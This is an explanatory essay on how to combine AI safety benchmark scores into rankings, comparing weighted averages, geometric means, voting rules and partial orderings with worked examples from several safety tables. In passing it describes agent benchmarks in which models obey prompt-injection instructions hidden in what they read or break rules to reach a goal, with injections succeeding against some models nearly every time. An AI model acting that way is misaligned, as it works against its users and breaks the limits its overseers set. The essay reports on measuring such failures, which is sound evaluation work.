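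| Model | Correlation | Other test | Average, full-range scale | Average, correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 70 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 85 | 77.5 | 62.5 |

Q wins on the scale that *aiXamine* uses, and P wins on the other. The official weights are equal on both scales, but a given difference in correlation counts twice as much on the other one.

Even when the scales look alike, a benchmark on which models' scores differ a lot affects the ranking more than one on which they differ little. In the HELM Safety table, HarmBench scores span 58 points on a 100-point scale, and no other benchmark's scores span more than 8. HarmBench has a fifth of the official weight, but ranking the six models by HarmBench alone would only swap Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are one point apart on it. SimpleSafetyTests barely separates the models, and AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*,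 an entry in a Stanford catalog of benchmarks, marks it as saturated.

This is a mistake only if the designers intended each benchmark to have the same influence on the ranking. If points are comparable, a category in which all the models do about equally well should have little effect on the choice between them.

Min-max scaling would even out that influence, but it's a bad idea because the order of two models can then depend on which other models are tested. It stretches each benchmark so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. HELM Safety doesn't do this, but its scores illustrate the problem. With min-max scaling, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would come second with an average of 0.73, and Gemini 2.5 Pro third with 0.71. Removing R1, the fifth-placed model, would reverse their order, because Claude would fall to 0.68 while Gemini stayed at 0.71. R1 has the lowest XSTest score, 0.95,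 and without it Claude's 0.96 would be the lowest and be scaled to 0.

Min-max scaling thus gives up the advantage that led Stanford to abandon win rates. Dividing by the standard deviation of the tested models' scores has the same problem. A suite can avoid it by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0% and 100% of prompts handled safely. The designers still have to defend those scales, but new models can't change them.

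### How a high average can include a bad score

Grok-4 averages 0.84 on HELM Safety despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench, because its scores of at least 0.92 on the other four benchmarks compensate. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for the more extreme dangers that DeepSight tests separately, where even top-ranked models can fail badly on a single risk. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, comes last on manipulation.

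A geometric mean makes it harder for a high score in one category to compensate for a low score in another. With two equally weighted categories, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the scores. Scores of 60 and 60 have the same ordinary average as scores of 90 and 30, but their geometric means are 60 and 52, so the balanced model ranks higher. Some compensation is still possible. Scores of 100 and 36 also have a geometric mean of 60, so a gain of 40 points in one category offsets a loss of 24 in the other. Only a score of zero can't be offset at all, because it makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other score is.

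*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which presents evidence relevant to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, uses a geometric mean to combine safety with capability. Its formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is the capability score and the reader sets w. At w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 gets 85 if its capability is 20, but only 60 if its capability is 60. The dashboard also has a worst-case setting, which counts only the lowest score that a model gets on each test item under different conditions. But it then averages those minimums, so good results on some items can still make up for bad results on others.

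Using a geometric mean may make little difference to real safety scores. On HELM Safety, it would lower Grok-4 from 0.84 to 0.80 and leave the order of all six models unchanged. A geometric mean is even less sensitive near the top of the scale. A model that improves from 90 to 99 has cut its failures by nine-tenths, but this counts as a 10% gain in the geometric mean.

The geometric mean is also hard to reconcile with the argument from expected harm. If every failure in a category does the same damage, an ordinary sum is correct, so someone who prefers the geometric mean needs a reason to reject the sum. One possible reason is that attackers look for a model's weakest category, so a category's exposure to attack rises as its score falls. An ordinary weighted score can't capture that, because its weights are the same for every model.

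### Rare failures and severe ones

Expected harm depends on severity, but most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on pass rates, which count a working poison recipe the same as a mildly offensive joke. Of the 36 that graded severity, only 14 justified their grades with support such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others relied on the designers' judgment or labels from a language model, or gave no justification.

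Weighting whole categories by severity doesn't fully solve this. If one model's privacy failures are mostly trivial and another's are mostly serious, no single privacy weight is right for both. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, deals with the problem by building severity into the score of each response:

harm = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the hazard level of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. E rates how usable the answer is, and N rates how much it adds to what people could already find, each from 1 to 4. Even the vaguest answer to a level-5 request scores 1.25, which is worse than the 1.00 for a complete answer to a level-1 request.

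The formula treats a level-5 hazard as exactly five times as bad as a level-1 hazard. Yu and colleagues object that such scales rarely come with evidence that the steps are equal. For this reason, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports the highest severity among the kinds of risk present in a response, along with the number of kinds, instead of adding severity grades. On its scale, telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5 and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1, but suggesting a saline rinse five times isn't as bad as telling a patient once to stop taking insulin.

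Models with similar average harm scores can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, according to *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026). The study tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each response for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and the researchers combined the ratings into a harm score. They then compared each model's overall average with its average on the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them.

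Their own results table doesn't support this. Wherever two models differ at least twofold in the worst 5%, their overall averages differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The two measures also rank the 11 models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Averages may hide more in suites that use pass rates, which don't weight the worst responses heavily as the SHARP harm score does. But this study gives little reason to think that a severity-sensitive average would badly misrank models.

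A bigger difficulty for expected harm is failures too rare to show up in testing. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a category, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one failure in that category is as bad as 1,000 ordinary failures, then with equal exposure the category could contribute anything from no harm to three times as much as an ordinary category in which the model fails on every prompt. The formula is still correct, but the result depends almost entirely on a failure rate that the suite hasn't measured well.

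### Where the weights could come from

In reply to critics who often say that nobody knows the right weights, defenders of weighted scores argue that experts can estimate them and publish the estimates for others to challenge. In the benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues had experts convert the four urgency levels of a clinical assessment tool into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The most urgent cases therefore count ten times as much as the mildest ones that call for any response.

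Money can also serve as a common scale. To estimate a platform's yearly liability for copyright violations, the same team multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright prompts (0.6%) by the share of relevant queries (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is on the order of $10,000. Harsher assumptions about damages, or a much larger platform, would make it 100 to 1,000 times larger. Only the ratios between categories matter for ranking models, so the platform's size cancels out, but the size of the damages still affects how much copyright counts relative to other harms.

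*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, also publishes its weights, so readers can dispute them. It counts a moderate harm as equal to 8 mild ones and a severe harm as equal to 24 mild ones. But the team chose these numbers by searching for weights that kept the ranking stable, and a stable ranking is no evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Weights from doctors or patients would be easier to defend, even if the ranking were less stable.

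Defenders also reply that people who choose from an unweighted table still weigh the categories. A company that reads the *aiXamine* table and picks Claude-4.5 over GPT-4o has judged that Claude's advantages outweigh GPT-4o's six leads, even if nobody wrote that down. Unwritten weights are harder to criticize and can change from one purchase to the next without anyone noticing.

This is a good argument against pretending to have no weights, but one purchase shows only that the buyer's rates of exchange between categories, if there are any, fall on one side of a line. A buyer who would reject any model below 60 on jailbreaks, however good its other scores, has no fixed rates at all. The argument also applies to whoever makes the decision, who is usually not the designer of the suite. A hospital and a video game studio get different queries and face different harms from a failure, so if weights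 reflect expected harm, the two should use different weights. That favors a weighted score for each use over one official ranking for everybody.

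## The case for voting rules

A hospital and a game studio may never agree on how many points of code security make up for a point of privacy. A voting rule doesn't require them to, because it uses only the order of the models in each category, not the size of the gaps between them.

### Orders don't depend on the scale

A voting rule uses only the order of the models in each category, so its result stays the same if a designer changes a category's scale in any way that keeps better scores above worse ones, including nonlinear changes. For example, a designer could replace the pass rate with the negative logarithm of the failure rate, which would make going from 98% to 99% count for far more than going from 58% to 59%. A weighted score might then produce a different winner, and somebody would have to defend one scale over the other.

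In the earlier example with the correlation test, the average favored model Q on one reasonable scale and model P on another. P leads on correlation and Q leads on the other test whichever scale the designer picks, so counting each test as one vote gives a tie both times. A tie doesn't help a buyer who has to choose, but the choice of scale no longer decides the result unnoticed.

Voting is most natural where scores have no common unit. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Voting-as-Evaluation, which can rank agents on 57 Atari games by treating each game as one voter. Points in different games aren't comparable, but the agents can still be ranked by their scores within each game.

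Safety suites have a milder version of this problem. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single score covering both needless refusals and missed ones fixes the weight of one kind of error relative to the other. The score also depends on the mix of requests, since a permissive model does better when most prompts are safe and a cautious model does better when most are unsafe. That mix no longer matters if over-refusal and safety alignment are separate categories with one vote each.

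Designers still have to decide which categories get a vote and how many. Gordienko and colleagues suggest counting a ranking two or three times if its criterion matters more. So voting still involves weights, but it removes the need to say what a point is worth.

### Four rules and the five models

In each harm category, the Borda count gives a model *n* − *r* points for coming *r*-th among *n* models. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) uses this formula to compare personal finance models. With five models, first place earns 4 points and last place earns none. When there are no ties, *n* − *r* is also the number of models that a model beats in that category, so the Borda count and mean win rate rank the models in the same order.

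A fourth rule, Kemeny's, considers every possible order of the models and picks the one with the fewest disagreements. A disagreement is counted each time a category ranks two models in the opposite order.

The table below shows the results of applying the plain average, the Borda count and pairwise majority to the *aiXamine* scores. The Borda column sums each model's ranks in the nine categories, so lower is better. Mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count.

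| Models compared | Plain average | Borda count | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude-4.5 | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude-4.5 | GPT-5 (16), Gemini 3 (17), Claude-4.5 (21) | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude-4.5 |
| The same and GPT-4o | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude-4.5, GPT-4o | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 (19 each), GPT-4o (25), Claude-4.5 (27) | GPT-5, Gemini 3, GPT-4o, Claude-4.5 |
| The same and Phi-4 | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude-4.5, GPT-4o, Phi-4 | Gemini 3 (21), GPT-5 (22), GPT-4o and Phi-4 (30 each), Claude-4.5 (32) | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Phi-4, GPT-4o, Claude-4.5 |

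Both voting rules reverse the order in which the average ranks Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o. A defender of voting would say that Claude-4.5 has the higher average only because of the jailbreak category, where scores happen to vary widely.

The top of the Borda column also changes. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 when three models are compared, ties with it when there are four and trails it when there are five, because Gemini 3 beats both GPT-4o and Phi-4 in one more category than GPT-5 does. Under pairwise majority, GPT-5 stays ahead of Gemini 3 throughout, by five categories to four. With five models, the Borda count therefore ranks GPT-5 second, even though it beats every other model one on one.

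The tie among four models depends on a difference of 0.04 points in over-refusal scores. Gemini 3 and GPT-4o both have 94.4 in the main table, but the detailed results of Deniz and colleagues give 94.43 and 94.39, so Gemini 3 gets the whole vote. With the rounded scores, it would get only half, and GPT-5 would stay narrowly ahead.

Mean win rate is unstable in this way, but *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* finds that it is relatively hard to game by training on selected tasks.

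Kemeny's rule gives the same order as pairwise majority whenever the majorities have no ties or cycles. For the five models, that order disagrees with the categories in 31 of 90 comparisons (ten pairs in each of nine categories), while the order by average disagrees in 36.

A statistical argument also supports minimizing disagreements. Suppose the models have one true order, and each category's ranking reproduces it with some errors. In the Mallows model, which Lanctot and colleagues use to generate test data, each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely by a constant factor. The most likely true order is then the one with the fewest total disagreements, which is the order Kemeny's rule selects. This argument is good when several tests measure the same thing, but much weaker for harm categories, because a model's strong privacy protection and poor resistance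 to jailbreaks aren't two noisy measurements of one quantity.

### Three patterns that prevent cycles

Pairwise majority is the most attractive of these rules if it produces an order, and Arrow's theorem shows only that it can't do so for every possible table. Gordienko and colleagues therefore ask for which tables it does. They study three patterns, and pairwise majority gives a transitive ranking and keeps Arrow's other conditions in any table that has one of them, although the first two patterns also require an odd number of voters. The voters in their paper are metrics such as accuracy and speed, but the mathematics is the same for harm categories.

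Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be put in one order where each metric ranks a single model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM MMLU's questions on human aging.

| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Newer GPT-4 | Older GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | GPT-3.5 | Older GPT-4 | Newer GPT-4 |
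| Short answers | Older GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Newer GPT-4 |

Each metric ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked when the models are placed in the order newer GPT-4, older GPT-4, GPT-3.5, because the older GPT-4, in the middle, never comes last.

To see why this prevents cycles, we can sort the metrics by where their favorites are on the line and take the middle one. Its favorite beats every model to its left, because the middle metric and all the metrics with favorites further right rank it higher, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for models to its right, so it wins overall. Removing the winner leaves a shorter line that is still single-peaked, so repeating the argument finds second place and then the rest of the order. Here the middle favorite is the older GPT-4, which beats both of the others by two metrics to one. GPT-3.5 then beats the newer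 GPT-4 by the same margin.

Rankings are group-separable if the models can be split into two groups so that every voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may differ on which group is on top. Each group must then split again in the same way, until only single models are left. In an invented example, K and L are cautious models, and M and N are permissive ones.

| Category | Order from safest |
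|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | K, L, M, N |
| Privacy | L, K, N, M |
| Over-refusal | M, N, K, L |

Two categories rank both cautious models, K and L, above both permissive models, M and N, and the third does the reverse, so K and L each beat both M and N by two to one. Because no permissive model beats a cautious one, no cycle can include models from both groups. K beats L and M beats N, so the full order is K, L, M, N.

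The third pattern is near-agreement. Rankings are distance-restricted (to degree 1, in the paper's terms) if any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models. Suppose two jailbreak tests give the order A, B, C, D and a third gives A, C, B, D. They disagree only about B and C. A fourth test couldn't swap A and B instead, because it would disagree with the third about two pairs. So all the disagreement must concern the same two neighbors, and the rest of the order stays the same however the majority ranks them. This also works for an even number of voters, although the two neighbors may then tie.

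### How often real results pass

Gordienko and colleagues tested these patterns on HELM MMLU with 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of three to six metrics. They checked each combination on all 57 exam subjects, which gave 198,702 cases. Pairwise majority was transitive in 93.65% of them, whereas it would be transitive in 66.64% with random rankings of the same sizes.

The team also found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is compatible with the 93.65%, which is a share of cases, because the search for cycles counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three metrics from a different list.

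The choice of metrics also raises the figure a lot. Four of the six measure accuracy and differ only in how closely the answer has to match, and the other two measure the speed and length of answers.

| Three metrics used | Transitive majority |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

In the first two rows, accuracy metrics that nearly agree can outvote all the other metrics. The last row is the best guide to a suite whose categories measure different things, and almost one in five cases in that row fail.

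Majority voting is less often transitive when it compares more models. With three metrics, it was transitive in 98.3% of cases for three models and 80.0% for nine. With random rankings of nine models, the figure was only 14.2%, so real results have some structure.

Results were mixed on two older collections of machine-learning tests. On PMLB, where six classifiers were scored for accuracy and two kinds of robustness, majority rule gave a complete, transitive ranking on 51 of 63 datasets. On OpenML, where seven classifiers were scored for accuracy and two computing times, it did so on only 40 of 80. Any one of the three patterns is sufficient for such a ranking, but they are far from necessary, since only four of the 80 OpenML datasets had one.

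The paper turns this into a procedure for benchmark designers:

1. Turn the scores into rankings and check for the three patterns. If one holds, use pairwise majority.
2. If none does, check the majority results directly, and report them if they form a complete, transitive ranking.
3. If they don't, look for a model that beats every other model.
4. If there is no such model, report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, along with the conflicting results inside the group. The user's priorities can then decide.

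Social choice theorists call the group in step 4 the Smith set. On OpenML, 21 of the 40 datasets without a full ranking still had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a Smith set smaller than the full list of models.

Step 1 adds little for a finished table, because a computer can quickly check the majority results directly. The patterns are more useful for explaining why a suite behaves well and for judging whether it's likely to keep doing so when new models are added.

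Gordienko and colleagues also recommend checking how much the result depends on which test questions are used. They randomly resampled the HELM MMLU questions many times for the cases where accuracy, speed and length gave a transitive ranking. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

### Would safety categories pass?

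All of these tests used capability benchmarks, so they don't show how often safety results would pass. One reason for doubt is that safety categories don't seem to lie on one line. A line from cautious to permissive might explain jailbreak resistance and over-refusal, since models that resist jailbreaks better also tend to refuse more harmless requests. But Deniz and colleagues found that privacy correlates only weakly with most of the other categories, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13. A model's place on that line is therefore a weak predictor of how well it protects privacy.

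The *aiXamine* table shows both outcomes. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude-4.5 are single-peaked along the line Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude-4.5. Gemini 3 refuses the fewest harmless requests and resists jailbreaks worst, while Claude-4.5 refuses the most and resists jailbreaks best. GPT-5 is in the middle and never comes last in any category. The three are also group-separable, because Claude-4.5 is always either first or last.

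Adding GPT-4o breaks both patterns. Among GPT-5, Gemini 3 and GPT-4o, GPT-4o comes last on hallucination, Gemini 3 on safety alignment and GPT-5 on over-refusal, so the three can't be arranged on a line where the middle model is never last. Majority rule still gives a full ranking of these models, and of all five with Phi-4, so the table passes at step 2.

It stops passing when GPT-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that ranks sixth by average, is added. GPT-5 beats Gemini 3, Gemini 3 beats GPT-120B and GPT-120B beats GPT-5, each by five categories to four. Kemeny's rule can't pick a winner either, because three orders of these models tie for the fewest disagreements, with 13 each, and each order puts a different model first.

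Step 4 does not narrow down the top 15 models by average, because the Smith set contains all 15. Even Grok 4.1, in thirteenth place, is included because it beats Phi-4, which beats GPT-4o, which beats Claude-4.5, which beats GPT-120B, which beats GPT-5.

GPT-5 beats 13 of the 14 other models. It loses only to GPT-120B, which scores higher in five categories. One of those is code security, where GPT-120B scores 80.10 and GPT-5 scores 79.72. If GPT-5 had scored 0.4 points higher there, it would have beaten every other model, and the procedure would have ended at step 3 with a clear winner. So a shortlist of 15 doesn't mean that the 15 models are about equally good.

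Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) provide a second safety table in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They ran 12 models on four tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads (prompt injection), and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a goal. The four rankings agreed very little, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement).

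Despite this disagreement, there are no cycles among the 11 models with complete results, but ties are a problem. Ten of the 11 have a perfect score on InjecAgent, so that test rarely affects a vote, and many models also have equal scores on another test. GPT-5.4 ties with both Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Opus 4.6, but Qwen beats Claude, so the ties aren't transitive. No model beats all the others. The Smith set is a shortlist of four models, these three and GPT-OSS-20B.

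Whether majority voting produces a ranking also depends on how closely matched the models are. *Close and Sort* (2026) examined language models' pairwise judgments of similarly able models and found majority cycles in 34.69% of 3,600 cases. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found none among four models, one of which was clearly the best. Neither paper used harm categories as voters, but the pattern is plausible. A majority ranking is most likely to work when one model is clearly ahead, though buyers need a ranking more when the models are close.

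### The size of a gap

The most serious objection to voting is that it ignores the size of each lead, and for severe harms the size may matter most. For example, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are both in the shortlist of four, although the prompt-injection attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against them essentially every time, compared with 50% of the time against Qwen 3.5 Plus. A company whose agent reads email from strangers would care about that difference more than almost anything else in the table, but a voting rule would treat 100% against 50% the same as 100% against 99%.

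An attack that always succeeds is alarming on any scale, so defenders of voting rules can't dismiss a large gap here as the result of an easy or badly chosen scale. That reply is fair when nobody knows what a point means, as with a rescaled correlation. Rankings also leave out how common each kind of request is, which Yu and colleagues included when they estimated failures.

Small leads cause the opposite problem, since a voting rule gives them a full vote even when they are noise. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had a language model grade six models' responses to harmful requests under 12 wordings of the grading instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but some in the middle swapped when the wording changed. In the copyright category, the measured rate of harmful responses moved by up to 39.6 percentage points.

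Designers can discount small leads by treating two models as tied in a category when the gap is within that category's margin of error. This keeps the main advantage of voting, which is that it requires no comparison between points in different categories. If the gap of 0.38 points in code security counted as a tie, GPT-5 and GPT-120B would be level at four categories each and the cycle would disappear. However, this rule produces more ties, and ties can be intransitive too, as the agent results show.

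No similar fix exists for large leads. A rule that gave an extra vote for a 40-point lead would treat 40 points on jailbreaks as equal in importance to 40 points on privacy, and voting was supposed to avoid that comparison.

### Top places for different groups of users

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) also proposes voting, but with different voters and a different goal. It starts from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. LMArena turns the votes into one quality score per model. Its formula assumes that people want roughly the same thing, because the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

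Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Every pairwise contest goes 60 to 40, so the leaderboard ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f. The top three are the models that the smaller group likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same pairwise results in which everyone's favorite is among a, b and c. Both populations produce the same leaderboard because it doesn't keep track of which votes came from the same person.

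The proposed remedy is a condition called local stability. The top *k* models are locally stable if, for every model outside them, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to all *k*. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three models, a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the top three are unstable and f should have one of the places. A stable leaderboard has to meet the condition for every *k*, from 1 to the length of the full list.

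The team's method fills the places in rounds. Each round picks models for users whom earlier rounds haven't served well, so a large minority eventually gets a model it likes. The method chooses which pairs to show each user as it runs, so the team couldn't run it on LMArena's existing votes. Instead, the team simulated users whose tastes clustered around LMArena's 20 largest prompt categories and had them rank 20 models. LMArena's formula violated local stability for the top four and top five places when tastes within each cluster were most alike, and for the top five when they varied moderately. The new method satisfied local stability at every list length.

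The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For a single group of *k* models, the proof limits the dissatisfied share to about 16/*k* rather than 1/*k*, which is no limit for groups of 16 or fewer. For a full ranking, the proven bound is about four times looser than that. The evidence that the method works for a top three or top ten therefore comes from the simulation.

A safety leaderboard could use the same condition with harm categories as voters. In the *aiXamine* table, Claude-4.5 is ahead of both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in three of the nine categories, and GPT-4o and Phi-4 are each ahead of both in at most two. Three of nine is less than half, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are a stable top two. But representation is less useful for harm categories than for people. A user who dislikes the first model on the list can pick the third. A company that deploys one model gets that model's weaknesses in every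 category, even if another model on the list would have protected privacy better.

A leaderboard can also represent users well without ranking models by safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked medical models by clinicians' preferences, then overrode a preference whenever clinicians had marked the preferred response as unsafe or inaccurate. Several conservative models moved up, and some that were persuasive but clinically weaker moved down. Different specialties tested different models on different tasks, which explains some of the movement. Still, even clinicians sometimes preferred answers that failed their own safety checks, and the general public is unlikely to do better.

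## The case for partial orderings

The plain average and pairwise majority put Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o in opposite orders. Someone who accepts neither method's assumptions and has no agreed weights can't say which model is safer. An accurate report would leave the two unranked and list the categories in which each one leads. A partial ordering leaves such pairs unranked but still ranks the pairs that every category puts in the same order.

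Two models can be unranked without being equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would put it ahead. But if GPT-4o gained one point in code security, Claude-4.5 would still be far better on jailbreaks, and someone who couldn't rank the two before still couldn't. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

### Dominance and the undominated set

A model is undominated if no other model is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. Together, such models form the undominated set. Adding two more models, D and E, to the three invented ones from earlier gives this table:

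| Model | Privacy | Jailbreak resistance | Code security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 58 | 78 |
| B | 66 | 64 | 82 |
| C | 62 | 61 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 75 |
| E | 90 | 50 | 70 |

A diagram can show the whole partial order. If a path leads only downward from one model to another, the upper model dominates the lower one.

```
  A       B
 / \      |
E   \     C
     \   /
       D
```

B dominates C and C dominates D, so B dominates D. No downward path connects A with B, or E with D, so those pairs are unranked. Dominance ranks five of the ten pairs, and only A and B are undominated.

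The set of undominated models always has at least one member. If we start from a dominated model and keep moving to one that dominates it, each move leads to a model that is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. No model can therefore appear twice, so the moves must end, and they end at an undominated model that dominates the first. A buyer who picks E therefore passes up A, which is safer in every category, and needs some other reason for the choice, such as price.

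Dominance meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness. It works for any table because it only compares scores within the same category. A model that is ahead in every category dominates. Being ahead in one category, such as privacy, is not enough by itself, so no category is a dictator. The order of two models depends only on their own scores. If A is at least as good as B in every category, and B is at least as good as C in every category, then A is at least as good as C in every category.

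Independence means that adding a model cannot change the order of any existing pair, but it can change which models are undominated. A new model that dominates A would remove A from the undominated set. This is easier to defend than the reversals under mean win rate, because the new model must be at least as good as A in every category.

A publisher who wants to turn the diagram into a column of ranks has to make a further choice. *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data* (Sankaran, Karlsson and Bientinesi, 2024) studies this problem for algorithms whose running times overlap, which can also leave pairs unranked. By the paper's definition, three rankings of A, B and C are reasonable: all three tied, A and B tied above C, or B alone above A and C. The scores give no reason to prefer one of these rankings over the others.

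Dominance also becomes rare as categories are added. If categories were unrelated and each was equally likely to favor either model, one of two models would dominate the other 25% of the time with three categories and 0.4% of the time with nine. Real categories are often correlated, which makes dominance more likely, but none of the five *aiXamine* models dominates another.

### Sen on choosing without a complete ranking

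Amartya Sen argued that an ordering with this many gaps is still useful for making a decision. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which no alternative beats. The two are the same in a complete ranking, but in a partial ordering there may be no best option. In the diagram, A and B are both maximal, and neither is at least as good as the other.

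Sen illustrated the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is best, but both are maximal, and starving is worse than either. The donkey can reasonably eat from either without establishing that they are equally good. Similarly, a company that needs a model can rule out C, D and E and pick either A or B without settling how those two compare.

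Sen also separated gaps in a ranking that more information might fill from gaps that would remain. Safety tables have both kinds. If two models are unranked because nobody has measured how often users attempt jailbreaks, measuring it may settle which ranks higher. More testing won't resolve a disagreement about whether leaking a patient's records is worse than writing exploitable code.

Critics of incomplete preferences point out that a series of permissible choices can leave a company with a worse model than it started with. Suppose model C is worse than model B in every category, but model A ranks neither above nor below either of them. A company could then switch from B to A and later from A to C, and each switch would be permissible. This is a real danger for companies that replace their models often and compare each new one only with the current one. They can avoid it by keeping every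 available model on the list of candidates, since B then rules out C.

### Dominance as agreement among all weights

Although dominance doesn't use weights, A is at least as good as B in every category exactly when A's weighted score is at least as high as B's for every set of non-negative weights.

To prove this, write A's scores as a₁ to aₙ, B's as b₁ to bₙ, and the weights as w₁ to wₙ. A's lead over B is

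w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

If A is at least as good in every category, no term is negative, so the lead isn't negative. Conversely, suppose A's weighted score is at least as high under every set of weights. One such set gives the first category a weight of 1 and all the others 0, which makes the lead a₁ − b₁. So A is at least as good in the first category, and the same argument applies to each of the others.

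Requiring every weight to be positive changes little. If A does worse than B in one category, a large enough weight on that category and tiny weights on the others will still put B ahead. If A dominates B, any set of positive weights puts A strictly ahead.

When model B Pareto-dominates model C, people who disagree about weights can still agree that B is safer, provided each of them wants higher scores. They also don't have to agree on scales, because stretching a category's scale never changes which model is ahead in it. When a pair is unranked, some weights put one model ahead and some put the other ahead, so a publisher who ranks the pair anyway is implicitly choosing some of those weights over others.

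The theorem applies to pairs of models, so it doesn't guarantee that every undominated model comes first under some set of weights. Suppose three models score 90 and 50, 50 and 90, and 65 and 65 in two categories. None dominates another, but under any weights one of the first two has a weighted score of at least 70, so the third never comes first. Someone who cares most about a model's weakest category would still prefer the third, and a shortlist based on dominance would include it.

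### Narrowing the range of weights

People rarely disagree completely about weights. They may agree that no category should count for less than a tenth of the total, or that privacy matters at least as much as code security. One model then ranks above another if it has the higher weighted score under every set of weights that meets the agreed conditions.

There are infinitely many such sets, but if the limits are linear, like the two just mentioned, it's enough to check the corners of the permitted range. Any permitted set of weights is a mixture of the corner sets, and a model's lead under it is the same mixture of its leads at the corners. A model that is ahead at every corner is therefore ahead under every permitted set.

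A's lead over B is 32 times the privacy weight, minus 6 times the jailbreak weight, minus 4 times the code weight. If every category must have at least 20% of the weight, the most extreme weightings give one category 60% and the other two 20% each. A leads by 17.2 points when privacy has 60%, by 2.0 when jailbreak does and by 2.8 when code does, so A ranks above B under every allowed weighting. If the minimum is 10%, B leads by 2 points when jailbreak has 80%, so the pair is unranked.

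| Minimum weight for each category | Rankings that all permitted weights support |
|---|---|
| 0% | B above C |
| 10% | B above C, A above C |
| 20% | A above B, B above C |
| 33⅓% | A above B, B above C (the plain average) |

Dominance is at one end of this spectrum and a single weighted score is at the other. Tighter limits on the weights can only add rankings, because they leave fewer sets of weights that could produce conflicting rankings.

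Agreeing only on the categories' order of importance can be enough to rank A and B. If privacy matters at least as much as jailbreaks, and jailbreaks at least as much as code security, every allowed weighting is a mix of privacy alone, the average of privacy and jailbreaks, and the average of all three. A leads B on these by 32, 13 and 7.3 points, so it ranks higher under every allowed weighting. If jailbreaks come first, B leads on jailbreaks alone but A still leads on the average of all three, so the pair is unranked again.

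Sen applied the same idea to people's welfare in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). We can judge that Romans as a whole were worse off when their city burned, even if Nero enjoyed it, without an exact rate of exchange between his pleasure and other people's suffering, because every rate in a wide range gives the same answer. Sen called this partial comparability.

Unlike dominance, however, limits on weights require some comparability between categories. If a designer divides all privacy scores by ten, B still dominates C. But with the same 20% minimum, B now ranks above A at all three corners, which reverses the unanimous verdict. People who agree on a range of weights must also agree on what a point in each category means.

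### Comparing distributions of responses

Dominance can also account for variation in a model's responses. A category score is usually an average, which can hide a few terrible responses among many good ones. Stochastic dominance compares the full distributions of responses.

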